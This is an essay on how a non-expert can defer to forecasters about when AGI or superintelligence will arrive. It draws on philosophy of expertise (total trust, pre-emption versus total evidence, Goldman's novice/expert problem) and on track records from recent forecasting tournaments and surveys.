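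Someone who defers to an expert has to end up on the same side of any given threshold as he does, but she need not adopt his number. An expert's self-doubt therefore does no harm. If he learned that the expert forecast was at least 60%, he would if anything raise his own estimate, so she can still expect to be above 60% when he is. Suppose an expert gives superintelligence by 2030 a 90% chance if it is in fact coming by then, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Either way he is closer to the truth than someone at 50%, so she should want him to place her bets. But she should not match his forecast. She knows that he says 90% only when superintelligence is coming by 2030, so on hearing "90%" she should go to 100%.

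A person totally trusts a forecaster about some quantity exactly when she expects his estimate to be at least as accurate as hers on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Roughly, a measure is reasonable if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this result from single quantities to all of a person's estimates taken together.

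The person must expect the expert to do better on every measure of accuracy, not just one. The best-known measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (counted as 1 or 0). Dorst and colleagues construct a case in which a person expects an expert to have a better Brier score than her own on every claim, yet does not trust him even on yes-or-no questions. A forecaster's good Brier scores are therefore evidence in his favour, but they don't by themselves show that she should let him make all her decisions.

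### A worked example

Most deference covers only some subjects. The bookkeeper might trust a forecaster about AI research but not about how fast accounting firms buy software. Dorst and colleagues found that when deference is limited like this, a person can totally trust an expert on a question without matching his forecast, even if the expert has no self-doubt.

Suppose the bookkeeper stands at 30% for superintelligence by the end of 2030, and a forecaster she respects is about to publish his own figure. She expects one of four figures. The numbers are invented:

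| His figure | Chance that he gives it | Her probability once she hears it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |

She thinks his middle forecasts are too extreme, with his 20% too low and his 60% too high, but she still totally trusts him. If she learned only that his forecast was 60% or more, hers would become (0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 90) / 0.3, or about 63%. If she learned only that it was 20% or less, hers would become (0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 30) / 0.7, or about 16%. Total trust also holds at the other thresholds.

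Suppose she is deciding whether to take a retraining course that costs $5,500 and will be worth $10,000 to her if superintelligence arrives by 2030, and nothing otherwise. The course is worth taking at any probability above 55%. At her present 30% she declines and gains nothing. If she acts on his figure, she enrols when he says 60% or 90%. There is a 30% chance that she enrols, and a 19% chance that she enrols and superintelligence arrives, so her expected gain is 0.19 × $10,000 − 0.30 × $5,500 = $250. If she instead uses his figure to update her own probability and acts on that, she enrols only when he says 90%, and her expected gain is 0.09 × $10,000 − 0.10 × $5,500 = $350.

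If she stays at 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. Copying his probabilities improves it to 0.146, and adjusting her own probability after hearing his improves it further, to 0.141.

Total trust is a demanding condition when forecasts are extreme, however. Suppose one row changes, so that when he says 90% she thinks the real chance is 70%. A course costing $8,000 is then a bad buy whenever he says 90%, but he would enrol her in it, so she would do better to decline without consulting him. Someone who thinks a forecaster is overconfident in his boldest predictions therefore can't let him make every decision. She can still learn a great deal from him, since hearing "90%" raises her own estimate to 70%.

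It is also not enough to trust the expert about each date separately. Dorst and colleagues give a counterexample with three possibilities, which we can treat as AGI arriving in the 2020s, in the 2030s or later. The person deferring gives these 17%, 56% and 27%. The expert gives them 45%, 10% and 45% if AGI is in fact coming in the 2020s, 15%, 70% and 15% if it is coming in the 2030s, and 30%, 10% and 60% if it is coming later. On any yes-or-no question about the three periods, if she learns only that his probability is at least some threshold, hers will be at least that high too. But suppose they are offered an investment that gains $2,900 if AGI comes in the 2020s, loses $300 if it comes in the 2030s and loses $1,300 if it comes later. The expert would accept it whichever of the three opinions he holds. She already knows this, so his acceptance gives her no new information, and by her own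 probabilities she expects to lose $26. A plan for a career or a pension also depends on several dates at once.

The usual models of deference assume that a person already has a probability to adopt for each report the expert might make, though nobody does. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, argues that this fits real people badly, and instead treats deference as a way of revising beliefs when a report arrives. The model is inspired by Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence. Still, before she opens a podcast, a person can ask herself what she would think if the expert said 90%, and what she would think if he said 5%. If she would dismiss one answer and be convinced by the other, she is not really deferring to him.

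### More information or better judgment

A forecaster's estimate can be better than the bookkeeper's because the forecaster knows more, or because he reasons better from what they both know. The philosopher Ned Hall calls the first kind of person a database expert and the second an analyst expert. After three months inside Anthropic, METR's staff were database experts on how fast the company was moving. A superforecaster working from public reports is mostly an analyst expert.

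Elga uses the distinction to say when copying goes wrong. Copying a weather forecaster's 5% for rain means deferring both to her information and to her judgment. Suppose he has secretly been seeding the clouds. Then he knows something she doesn't, and 5% is too low for him. But if he trusts her judgment he should still let her guide him, by believing what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru, and the rule is

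π(A | advisor has P′) = P′(A | X),

where X is whatever he knows and she doesn't.

Someone deciding whether to adopt a forecast sometimes knows something relevant that the forecaster doesn't. For example, a forecaster might give a job like a bookkeeper's a 50% chance of disappearing by 2030, while the bookkeeper knows that her employer has just signed a contract for software to replace her. She should ask what the forecaster would say about her job if he knew about the contract.

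The rule works only for information the forecaster lacks. Her experience of software getting invoices wrong probably doesn't qualify when the question is superintelligence by 2030, because a professional AI forecaster already knows about such mistakes and has allowed for them. If she hears 60% and subtracts ten points for the invoices, she counts the same evidence twice. She would also have to guess how the forecaster would weigh her information, which is hard for someone who consulted him because she couldn't weigh the evidence herself. Often she would do better to send him the evidence and wait for his answer.

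Someone can also have excellent information and handle it badly. Elga's example is a forecaster who has all the weather data and is visibly drunk. The forum post *Deference for Bayesians* describes a more common case, arguing that many experts rely too much on the published studies in their field and too little on theory, common sense and evidence from neighbouring fields, a habit the economist Bryan Caplan has called "myopic empiricism". Mowshowitz similarly complains that people discounted the AI companies' own accounts until METR confirmed them.

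Separating information from judgment also helps the bookkeeper decide how far to follow the METR report. METR's staff saw things inside Anthropic that no outsider could see, so she has every reason to take their estimate of the speed of research there over her own. Their three months inside one company gave them much less of an advantage on Tadepalli's question of whether skill at AI research will carry over to everything else. A person who adopts "superintelligence by 2030" because METR's staff were inside Anthropic is deferring to them on a question they did not go there to study.

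### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

In the worked example, the bookkeeper still gave her own view some weight after hearing the forecaster. Some philosophers think she shouldn't. Linda Zagzebski, who adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that an authority's belief gives a person a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces her other reasons for or against the claim. The person remembers those other reasons but doesn't weigh them, just as a driver who stops at a red light may know she is in a hurry but doesn't weigh that against the law.

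Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* defends the opposing view, usually called the total evidence view. It holds that an expert's word is always one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very weighty one, to add to the rest of what a person knows. On this view, experts are advisors and never authorities in Zagzebski's sense.

The main argument for pre-emption is Raz's track-record argument. Applied to the bookkeeper and a forecaster, it runs like this:

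1. There is a range of questions on which she is wrong more often than he is.
2. Suppose she makes up her own mind on each question, then gives his view some extra weight and goes with whichever side comes out heavier.
3. Where she ends up agreeing with him, she is wrong exactly as often as he is.
4. Where she still disagrees with him, she is wrong as often as she was before, which is more often than he is.
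5. So she can match his record only by following him every time, and that means letting his view replace hers.

Numbers make the argument look strong. Suppose he is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, she is right on 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 44% of the questions, and he will be right in about 73% of those disagreements. If she sides with herself in a random quarter of them, she will be right 75% of the time overall, compared with 80% if she always defers to him. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

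Lackey replies that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Even if the bookkeeper should follow the forecaster every time, she need not discard her own reasons. She could keep them all and find that his view always outweighs them, and her record would be just as good. Lackey also argues that she would do better by following him except when she is certain he is wrong.

Defenders of pre-emption reply to that second point that the exception helps only if she can tell when he is wrong, and if she can, then she is the better judge of those questions and he was never an authority on them. This is a fair answer to someone who overrules forecasters on a hunch. But it doesn't cover cases like the worked example, in which she would let him place any bet on superintelligence by 2030 for her and still does better by lowering his 60% to 50%. Raz's argument assumes that she has no other relevant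 information, but she knows how he tends to err, and that is relevant. That knowledge is about him and needn't be about AI, so the example is a better argument against copying his number than against setting aside her own amateur opinions on the technology.

The best-known objection to pre-emption is that it permits blind trust. If a physician you trust prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and the physician's view replaces your reasons, it seems you should start taking them. Zagzebski answers that you are surer that you shouldn't take the pills than that the physician is a good guide to your health, so you should stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey replies that people often don't stop. Members of cults and white supremacist groups conscientiously judge that their leaders know best, because the group supplied the beliefs they judge with. She also argues that a claim can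 seem outrageous to someone only in light of their other evidence, which pre-emption was supposed to have set aside.

A defender of pre-emption can say that she sets it aside only as evidence about the pills and may still use it as evidence about the physician. This makes pre-emption consistent, but it then requires nearly as much weighing as Lackey's view.

Elga says he would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow but would think her crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. Many people think a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is just as crazy. They have weaker grounds, because long experience tells us that eggplants don't fall from the sky, and nobody has comparable experience of what AI can't do. The typical AI researcher was wrong by decades about when an AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, and someone who dismissed every forecaster who sounded crazy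 would have dismissed the people who got that right. The bookkeeper can use the 4,000-pill defence only if she has strong evidence against a forecast, and a feeling that it is far-fetched isn't strong evidence.

Pre-emption also assumes that she is sure who the authority is, and she rarely is. She can allow for this by weighting the two views by her confidence in the forecaster. If he says 60%, she would say 10% on her own, and she is 97% sure that he is the better judge, she ends up at 0.97 × 60 + 0.03 × 10 = 58.5%, which is almost the same as copying him. If she is 70% sure, she ends up at 45%. Her earlier move from 10% to 30% on account of Patel and the full-time forecasters makes sense under this formula if their figure is around 60% and she is 40% sure that they are better judges than she is. The formula assumes that she knows nothing they don't, and she would need something more elaborate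 if they disagreed among themselves. But under it, her own view stops counting only when she is certain that they are better judges, and to that extent it supports the total evidence view.

Lackey also objects that someone who has replaced her own reasons with an authority's view has nothing to fall back on if she loses faith in that authority, because she has had no cause to collect evidence or listen to opponents. Patel's listeners were in some danger of this in November, when he changed his forecast. Those who had simply adopted his old view, that superintelligence was most of a decade away, had to either accept his new date or start from scratch. Those who had kept track of his reasons could ask which of them had changed.

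Lackey's advisors should therefore explain themselves and answer questions. She thinks this also helps laypeople choose between experts who disagree, because they can tell who explains well even when they can't tell who is right. That seems too optimistic for forecasting. Patel explains things very well, but he also did when he was giving a different date. A clear explanation helps the bookkeeper judge the argument for herself, but it is weak evidence that the speaker's probabilities are accurate.

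### When the authority is an AI system

The bookkeeper could also put the question to a chatbot. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems already qualify as authorities, because they are in a much better position than their users on some subject, as certain systems for reading medical scans are. Lange considers and rejects the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. The objections to pre-emption get worse, Lange thinks, when the authority is a machine. Its general success leads people to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It can shape what they read in ways they don't see, and many systems return a verdict with no reasons attached, so a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for the machine's gets nothing to put in its place. (This last complaint fits a scan reader better than a chatbot, which will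 give reasons for any date it offers.)

Lange's alternative is a version of the total evidence view. By default the user defers to a system of proven reliability, but she withholds or revisits that deference on any of four grounds:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it;
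- she has reasons of her own that it plausibly did not consider.

When none of these exceptions applies, she does what a pre-emptionist would do. The two views differ only in the exceptions, although Lange expects them to keep people alert and stop experts from losing their skills.

A chatbot's date for AGI does not meet the standard for deference. Nobody has shown that chatbots can reliably predict when AGI will arrive, and some serious forecaster will disagree with any date one gives. A chatbot whose training ended before November may also not know about the METR report. Lange concedes that few current systems meet the standard, and that the closest do narrow work, such as medical imaging, under constant checking.

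If the bookkeeper withholds deference, she still lacks the number she needs. She could treat the chatbot's answer as weak evidence and shift her view slightly. The total evidence view allows this, but it is hard to express using Lange's choice between deferring and withholding. Another difficulty is that some of the same grounds for withholding deference apply to people. Nobody has validated Kokotajlo's or Erdil's ability to predict when AGI will arrive, and the two disagree.

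### Whether AGI forecasting has experts

A more basic objection is that this field has no experts to defer to. Lackey sets out two versions of this worry for subjects such as religion, politics and philosophy. The first is that if expertise requires knowledge, there are no experts, because people who are equally well placed but disagree have no grounds to prefer their own answers, and so none of them knows. The second is that experts may exist, but outsiders can't identify them without an independent way to check who is right, and in these fields the checks are disputed too. Both worries seem to apply strongly to AGI forecasting, because the forecasters disagree and AGI has not arrived, so no forecast of its arrival date has been confirmed.

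One reply, which Lackey takes from Alvin Goldman, distinguishes a field's main questions from questions about the state of the evidence. Forecasters who disagree about the date can agree on what METR measured and on which arguments matter, and they know these things far better than the bookkeeper does. They therefore still have a kind of expertise, but it helps her understand the debate and doesn't give her a date. Another reply is that an expert doesn't need knowledge, as long as what he says is reliably true. One of the forecasters may well be reliable in this way, but she can't tell which.

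The better reply is that she doesn't need an expert in so strong a sense. Lange treats expertise as absolute, a threshold of competence that someone either reaches or doesn't, and authority as relative. An adult who knows a little biology can be an authority on fish for a small child. Total trust is relative in the same way, since it requires only that she expect his estimates to be more accurate than hers. Even if everyone is bad at predicting when AGI will arrive, some people may still be better at it than she is, and she gains by moving her forecast towards theirs.

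How much less bad they are depends on the question. Some questions on the way to AGI get answered. METR publishes how long a task AI can complete, and in Todd's comparison of past predictions with events, company leaders did better than nearly everyone else. The bookkeeper therefore has evidence about whose estimates to prefer for the next year or two of AI research. No forecaster has a track record on the step from there to software that can do any job, including hers. She can reasonably move most of the way to a good forecaster's figure on what AI will do inside the laboratories by 2028, but much less of the way on what follows from it. She can also reasonably keep a wide range of estimates on the second question, even if the forecaster doesn't.

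## How a non-expert can choose between forecasters

The bookkeeper can move towards a good forecaster's estimate only if she can tell which forecasters are good. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon AI will outdo every human expert, and she knows too little about AI to work out which of them is closer to the truth.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set out the standard version of this problem. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other, and she has no opinions of her own about their field, or none she trusts enough to judge the experts by. Goldman compares her to a juror who didn't see a crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and how good their eyesight is. He asks whether a novice can run similar checks on people whose expertise is intellectual.

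He calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric to her, and she is also badly placed to judge how well they support the conclusion. But an esoteric statement can become exoteric. Goldman's example is an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person today could only guess whether it will happen, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can look up. The claims behind a short AI timeline vary in the same way:

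| Statement | Can the bookkeeper check it? |
|---|---|
| An AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem | Yes, since September 2026 |
| METR's staff think Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before | Yes, by reading their report |
| AI accounts for most of that gain | No |
| An AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else | Not yet |
| Superintelligence will exist by the end of 2030 | At the end of 2030 |

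The last two rows differ from the eclipse because nobody can calculate when superintelligence will arrive. For the eclipse, the novice only has to find an astronomer, who can calculate it, but even the best forecaster of superintelligence can give her only a probability.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts by third parties (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

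### Arguments, agreement and credentials

The bookkeeper has to choose between Kokotajlo and Erdil because she can't follow their arguments well enough to see which is sound. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from an argument she can't assess. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point the other makes, and the other never has one in return, she has some reason to think the first expert knows more. She can check, for example, whether the people who expect superintelligence soon after automated AI research have answered Tadepalli's objection by explaining where the AI would get its data about other fields, even if she can't judge their explanation.

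Goldman warns that this test is delicate, since a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than he is. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks it is close to useless in a lasting dispute, because people who have defended a position for years have a reply to every objection. He expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. In timeline debates, the test can expose someone who hasn't thought about an obvious objection. It helps much less in choosing between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who have both long defended their views in public.

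Agreement from other experts adds weight only to the extent that they didn't simply copy one another, as the followers of Goldman's imaginary guru do. The next section examines how much weight it adds.

Goldman treats degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as a record of approval by other experts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson also ranks them, placing a PhD above a master's degree and an active researcher above someone who only has the PhD. Judging people by these credentials works well for doctors. But Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, points out that "expert" can mean either someone with the public status of an authority or someone who is reliably right. Only reliability guarantees that a person deserves a novice's trust, but it is hard for her to detect, whereas she can easily look up status.

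Credentials are a poor guide to accuracy in AI forecasting. No degree certifies skill at predicting AGI, and a doctorate in machine learning certifies that its holder can do research on AI systems. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys had some of the best credentials in the field, but the typical respondent's prediction about the Millennium Prize problem was still decades too late. "Superforecaster" is a better credential because people earn it by making accurate predictions. But they earn it mainly on questions about politics and economics over a year or so, which may not prepare them to predict AI decades ahead.

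### What company leaders gain

Goldman thinks that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and no other reason to prefer either, she should trust the second. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

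Some people suspect that the heads of AI companies predict AGI will arrive soon because such predictions attract investors and staff. Another suspicion is that they talk about the danger of extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to distract regulators from more ordinary harms.

Bias makes a forecast less useful, but not useless, as an invented example shows. The bookkeeper gives AGI within five years a 30% chance. She thinks a company head would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't, so his prediction should raise her estimate only to 39%. An independent forecaster, who would predict it 70% of the time if it were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't, would raise her estimate to 60%. If each instead said that AGI was more than five years away, the independent forecaster would lower her estimate to 14%, but the company head would lower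 it to 10%, because he had a reason to say the opposite.

The suspicion that AI companies talk about danger to sell AI fits some of the record. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could lead to human extinction. But if such talk reliably helped to sell AI, the leaders of other technology companies should have joined in, and most of them, with Elon Musk the main exception, played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, told the New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED the same year that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast," which counts against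 the idea that short timelines are always good for business.

Sam Altman's statements are harder to interpret. In February 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, while running OpenAI, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. Perhaps he was sincere in 2015 and later came under pressure from investors and regulators, or learned something reassuring. Or perhaps he used fear while it helped him raise money and stopped when it no longer did. If he was responding to pressure or using fear to raise money, what he said changed with his interests, so a listener should give his later reassurance less weight than an outsider's.

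There is better evidence on short timelines because some of the predictions can now be checked. In Todd's comparison, the company leaders did better than nearly everyone else, so a listener who ignored them because of their interests would have had a less accurate timeline. The leaders may have been right for the wrong reasons, but they had also seen their companies' unreleased systems.

Independent forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project's reputation depends heavily on a scenario named after the year 2027, and a well-known sceptic can lose face by changing his mind. Levy illustrates the general problem with climate science, where sceptics accuse mainstream scientists of following grant money. He thinks the accusation is mostly wrong, but that a novice who is really unsure whom to trust can't show this by looking at incentives.

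### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

A field can lean one way even if no one in it has a financial interest in the answer. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to work on it. Suppose 1,000 equally capable people hear the arguments, and 900 put the chance of catastrophe at about 2% while 100 put it at about 30%. If one in a hundred of the first group and one in five of the second go to work on the problem, the field will contain 9 people at 2% and 20 at 30%. The median estimate in the field will be 30%, although the median among everyone who heard the arguments was 2%.

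The same thing happens with timelines, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend years forecasting it. A 2025 survey by the AI Digest, a site that tracks AI progress, suggests how large the effect can be. It recruited respondents mainly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, according to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. AI Impacts' 2023 respondents, chosen for their publications, had given 2047 for much the same milestone. About three-quarters of the AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, compared with at most about half of AI Impacts' researchers.

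Selection isn't the only possible explanation, because people may also become worried by learning more. To tell the two apart, the bookkeeper could look at people who started out unconvinced and changed their minds. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in effective altruism, publicly dismissed worries about AI, later came to share them, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Patel's move to a shorter timeline is some evidence for the same reason. She should look just as hard for people who became less worried, though they are probably harder to find because people who stop worrying about a subject often stop writing about it.

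### The record so far

Goldman suspects that track records are the novice's best evidence. Once a prediction's date has passed, a novice can check whether it was right, even if she could not have made it herself. Repeated success is especially strong evidence when there were many possible answers, since a doctor could not keep choosing the right medicine out of tens of thousands by guessing.

AI forecasters have only recently begun to have records of this kind. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had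 assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best AI score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

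Experts and superforecasters both expected much slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts tended to expect faster progress in their own fields than superforecasters did, which made them less accurate on climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

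The tournament gives the bookkeeper little reason to prefer either superforecasters or experts. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. She would have gained far more by using that median than by picking the best group. But the median would not have corrected an error that nearly all the forecasters made, and nearly all of them underestimated how fast AI would progress.

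She should also have listened to at least some of these people rather than guessing, since educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

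Respondents to the AI Digest's survey did better on AI. There were 421 of them, most with some professional or academic experience of AI but no more than five years of it. They forecast where various measures would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
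| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

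The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, even though scores had risen enormously in a year, but were much less accurate about AI's effects outside the lab. They were also overconfident about revenue. Of the 111 people who gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, only 58% gave one that did.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* finished in the top tenth of 413 people. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who forecast before OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model made several of the questions easier. These ranks cover only staff who agreed to be named, so the group as a whole may have done worse. Still, these three are good people to ask for a forecast of next year's AI benchmarks.

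### From next year to the coming decades

Neither study found a link between short-run accuracy and any particular view of the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

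The AI Futures Project notes that its respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, so we are "naively" on track for it in 2030. But people with later dates were about as accurate on benchmarks, so by the same reasoning we are also on track for those dates.

In Epoch AI's account of their disagreement, Erdil forecasts a later date than Lifland because he thinks benchmark scores are a weaker sign of how close AI is to doing everything people do, not because he expects the scores to rise more slowly. If two forecasters expect the same scores, the scores can't show which of them is right about how close AI is to that point. Revenue might be a better test, because a system that firms pay for has to be useful outside a benchmark. Actual revenue was nearly double the median forecast, which is evidence against the view that AI was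 becoming more impressive but not more useful.

The bookkeeper can therefore use track records to reject some long timelines but not others. If a forecaster expected AGI in 2060 because AI would struggle with mathematics, the Olympiad result refutes that reason, but it doesn't count against a forecaster who chose the same date because firms take decades to reorganise around new technology. She should find out why a forecaster expects AGI to be far off and check whether that reason has held up.

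The evidence also comes from few questions. The tournament's 38 questions covered several fields, and only four of the AI results came with published probabilities for both groups. The AI Digest had about ten questions with clear answers, most of them about the same few companies in the same year, so one surprising model could settle several at once. With several hundred people competing on so few questions, some would place near the top by luck.

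Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to show how early luck can mislead a whole group. A community of scientists tries to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round, some reason more carefully than others, and all of them can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. When they also adjusted their beliefs towards those of the best predictors, the community became less accurate than when each scientist worked alone. In the first rounds, some scientists had good records by chance, and others copied them. After that, they all believed much the same thing, so their records could no longer show who reasoned well. When the scientists waited 50 tosses before listening to anyone, listening helped a great deal.

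Nobody has 50 independent results on AI timelines. More will come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions are due to be resolved. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

People have argued most fiercely about the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, with Bostrom, did more than anyone else to develop and popularise the idea that AI could cause human extinction. In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that extinction was now almost certain and that people could at best "die with dignity". In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate because of who had made it, and argued that they should give it no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent a lot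 of time on the subject.

Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably by 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he said superintelligence would probably come from a few programmers with little computing power who had a crucial insight, after which their AI would rewrite its own code and quickly transform the world. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's arguments for this had been weak and that the huge role of computing power and data since then had counted against him.

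Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. The 2008 example has also become harder to score. In 2026, METR's staff judged that AI was speeding up AI development, which is part of what Yudkowsky predicted, but they saw this at a company with vast computing power, not in a basement.

Another AI safety researcher replied under the post that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a big claim. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. The researcher saw deference mainly as a way to decide which ideas to take seriously.

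The same researcher raised a problem that applies to every track record. Forecasters who publish their independent impressions will often look less accurate than those who first adjust towards everybody else's opinion. If readers then defer to the people with the best records, they end up following people who were themselves deferring to others, and the people who did the original thinking lose influence.

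Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having reliable probabilities. Another participant illustrated why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that could cause extinction is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would be if AI posed no such risk, because humanity would almost certainly die anyway. If the chance is below 50%, preventing the pandemic is still worth more than half as much. A charity choosing between the two causes needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

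In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't shown how to weigh the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject, and that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He still thought that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, because someone can be early just by being too confident, and pioneers can become attached to their theories.

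Garfinkel has the better case on the question he asked, whose number to adopt, but the critic is the better guide for a reader deciding which arguments to study. Neither side could calculate a score, because Yudkowsky had never answered a fixed set of questions and Garfinkel chose which predictions to count. The tournament and the AI Digest's survey avoid this problem because all participants choose from one list of questions written by someone else, but they include only questions that will have clear answers soon.

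### Whether to give up choosing

Levy thinks the search for criteria is a mistake. He agrees that reliable experts tend to have better credentials, fewer conflicts of interest and so on, but argues that in a lasting dispute a novice can't apply these tests properly without the expertise she lacks. To know whether a consensus is trustworthy, for example, she must know how much scientists in that field should rely on one another, and only people in the field know that.

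Levy compares a novice who judges a dispute between experts to an expert who gives a verdict on a question in another field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. We rightly distrust a virologist's confident verdict on the economics of lockdowns. The novice has even less relevant training, so Levy thinks we should distrust her verdict at least as much.

Levy thinks people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities trusts the people they employ, while someone who trusts a television channel that doubts climate change applies the same criteria just as conscientiously and trusts the experts it invites. The bookkeeper trusts METR because Patel, whom she already trusts, cites it. If she had started with a podcaster who thought AI was a bubble, she might now trust other sources just as much. Levy thinks advice to novices can do little about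 this. He would rather change their surroundings, so that reliable sources reach more people and signs of expertise are harder to fake.

This explains a good deal about how people form their timelines, but Levy's argument is weaker when applied to track records. He says that if a record were easy to read, people would already have read it and the dispute would be over. That is plausible for climate change, where the sides have argued over much the same evidence for decades. But new public results that bear on AI timelines appear every year, so a record that couldn't distinguish two forecasters in 2025 may do so in 2028. The bookkeeper also doesn't have to declare a winner, since she can gain a little accuracy by giving one forecaster somewhat more weight than another, even if her reasons are imperfect.

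*The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2025) describes how people could come to trust experts without already trusting anyone. In its computer model, which uses a large set of real people's probability judgments, nobody starts out labelled as an expert. Each member of a community gradually gives more weight to others who outperform them. The members learned to defer to the better judges even when each learned only from their own experience, and they learned faster when they shared information about reputations.

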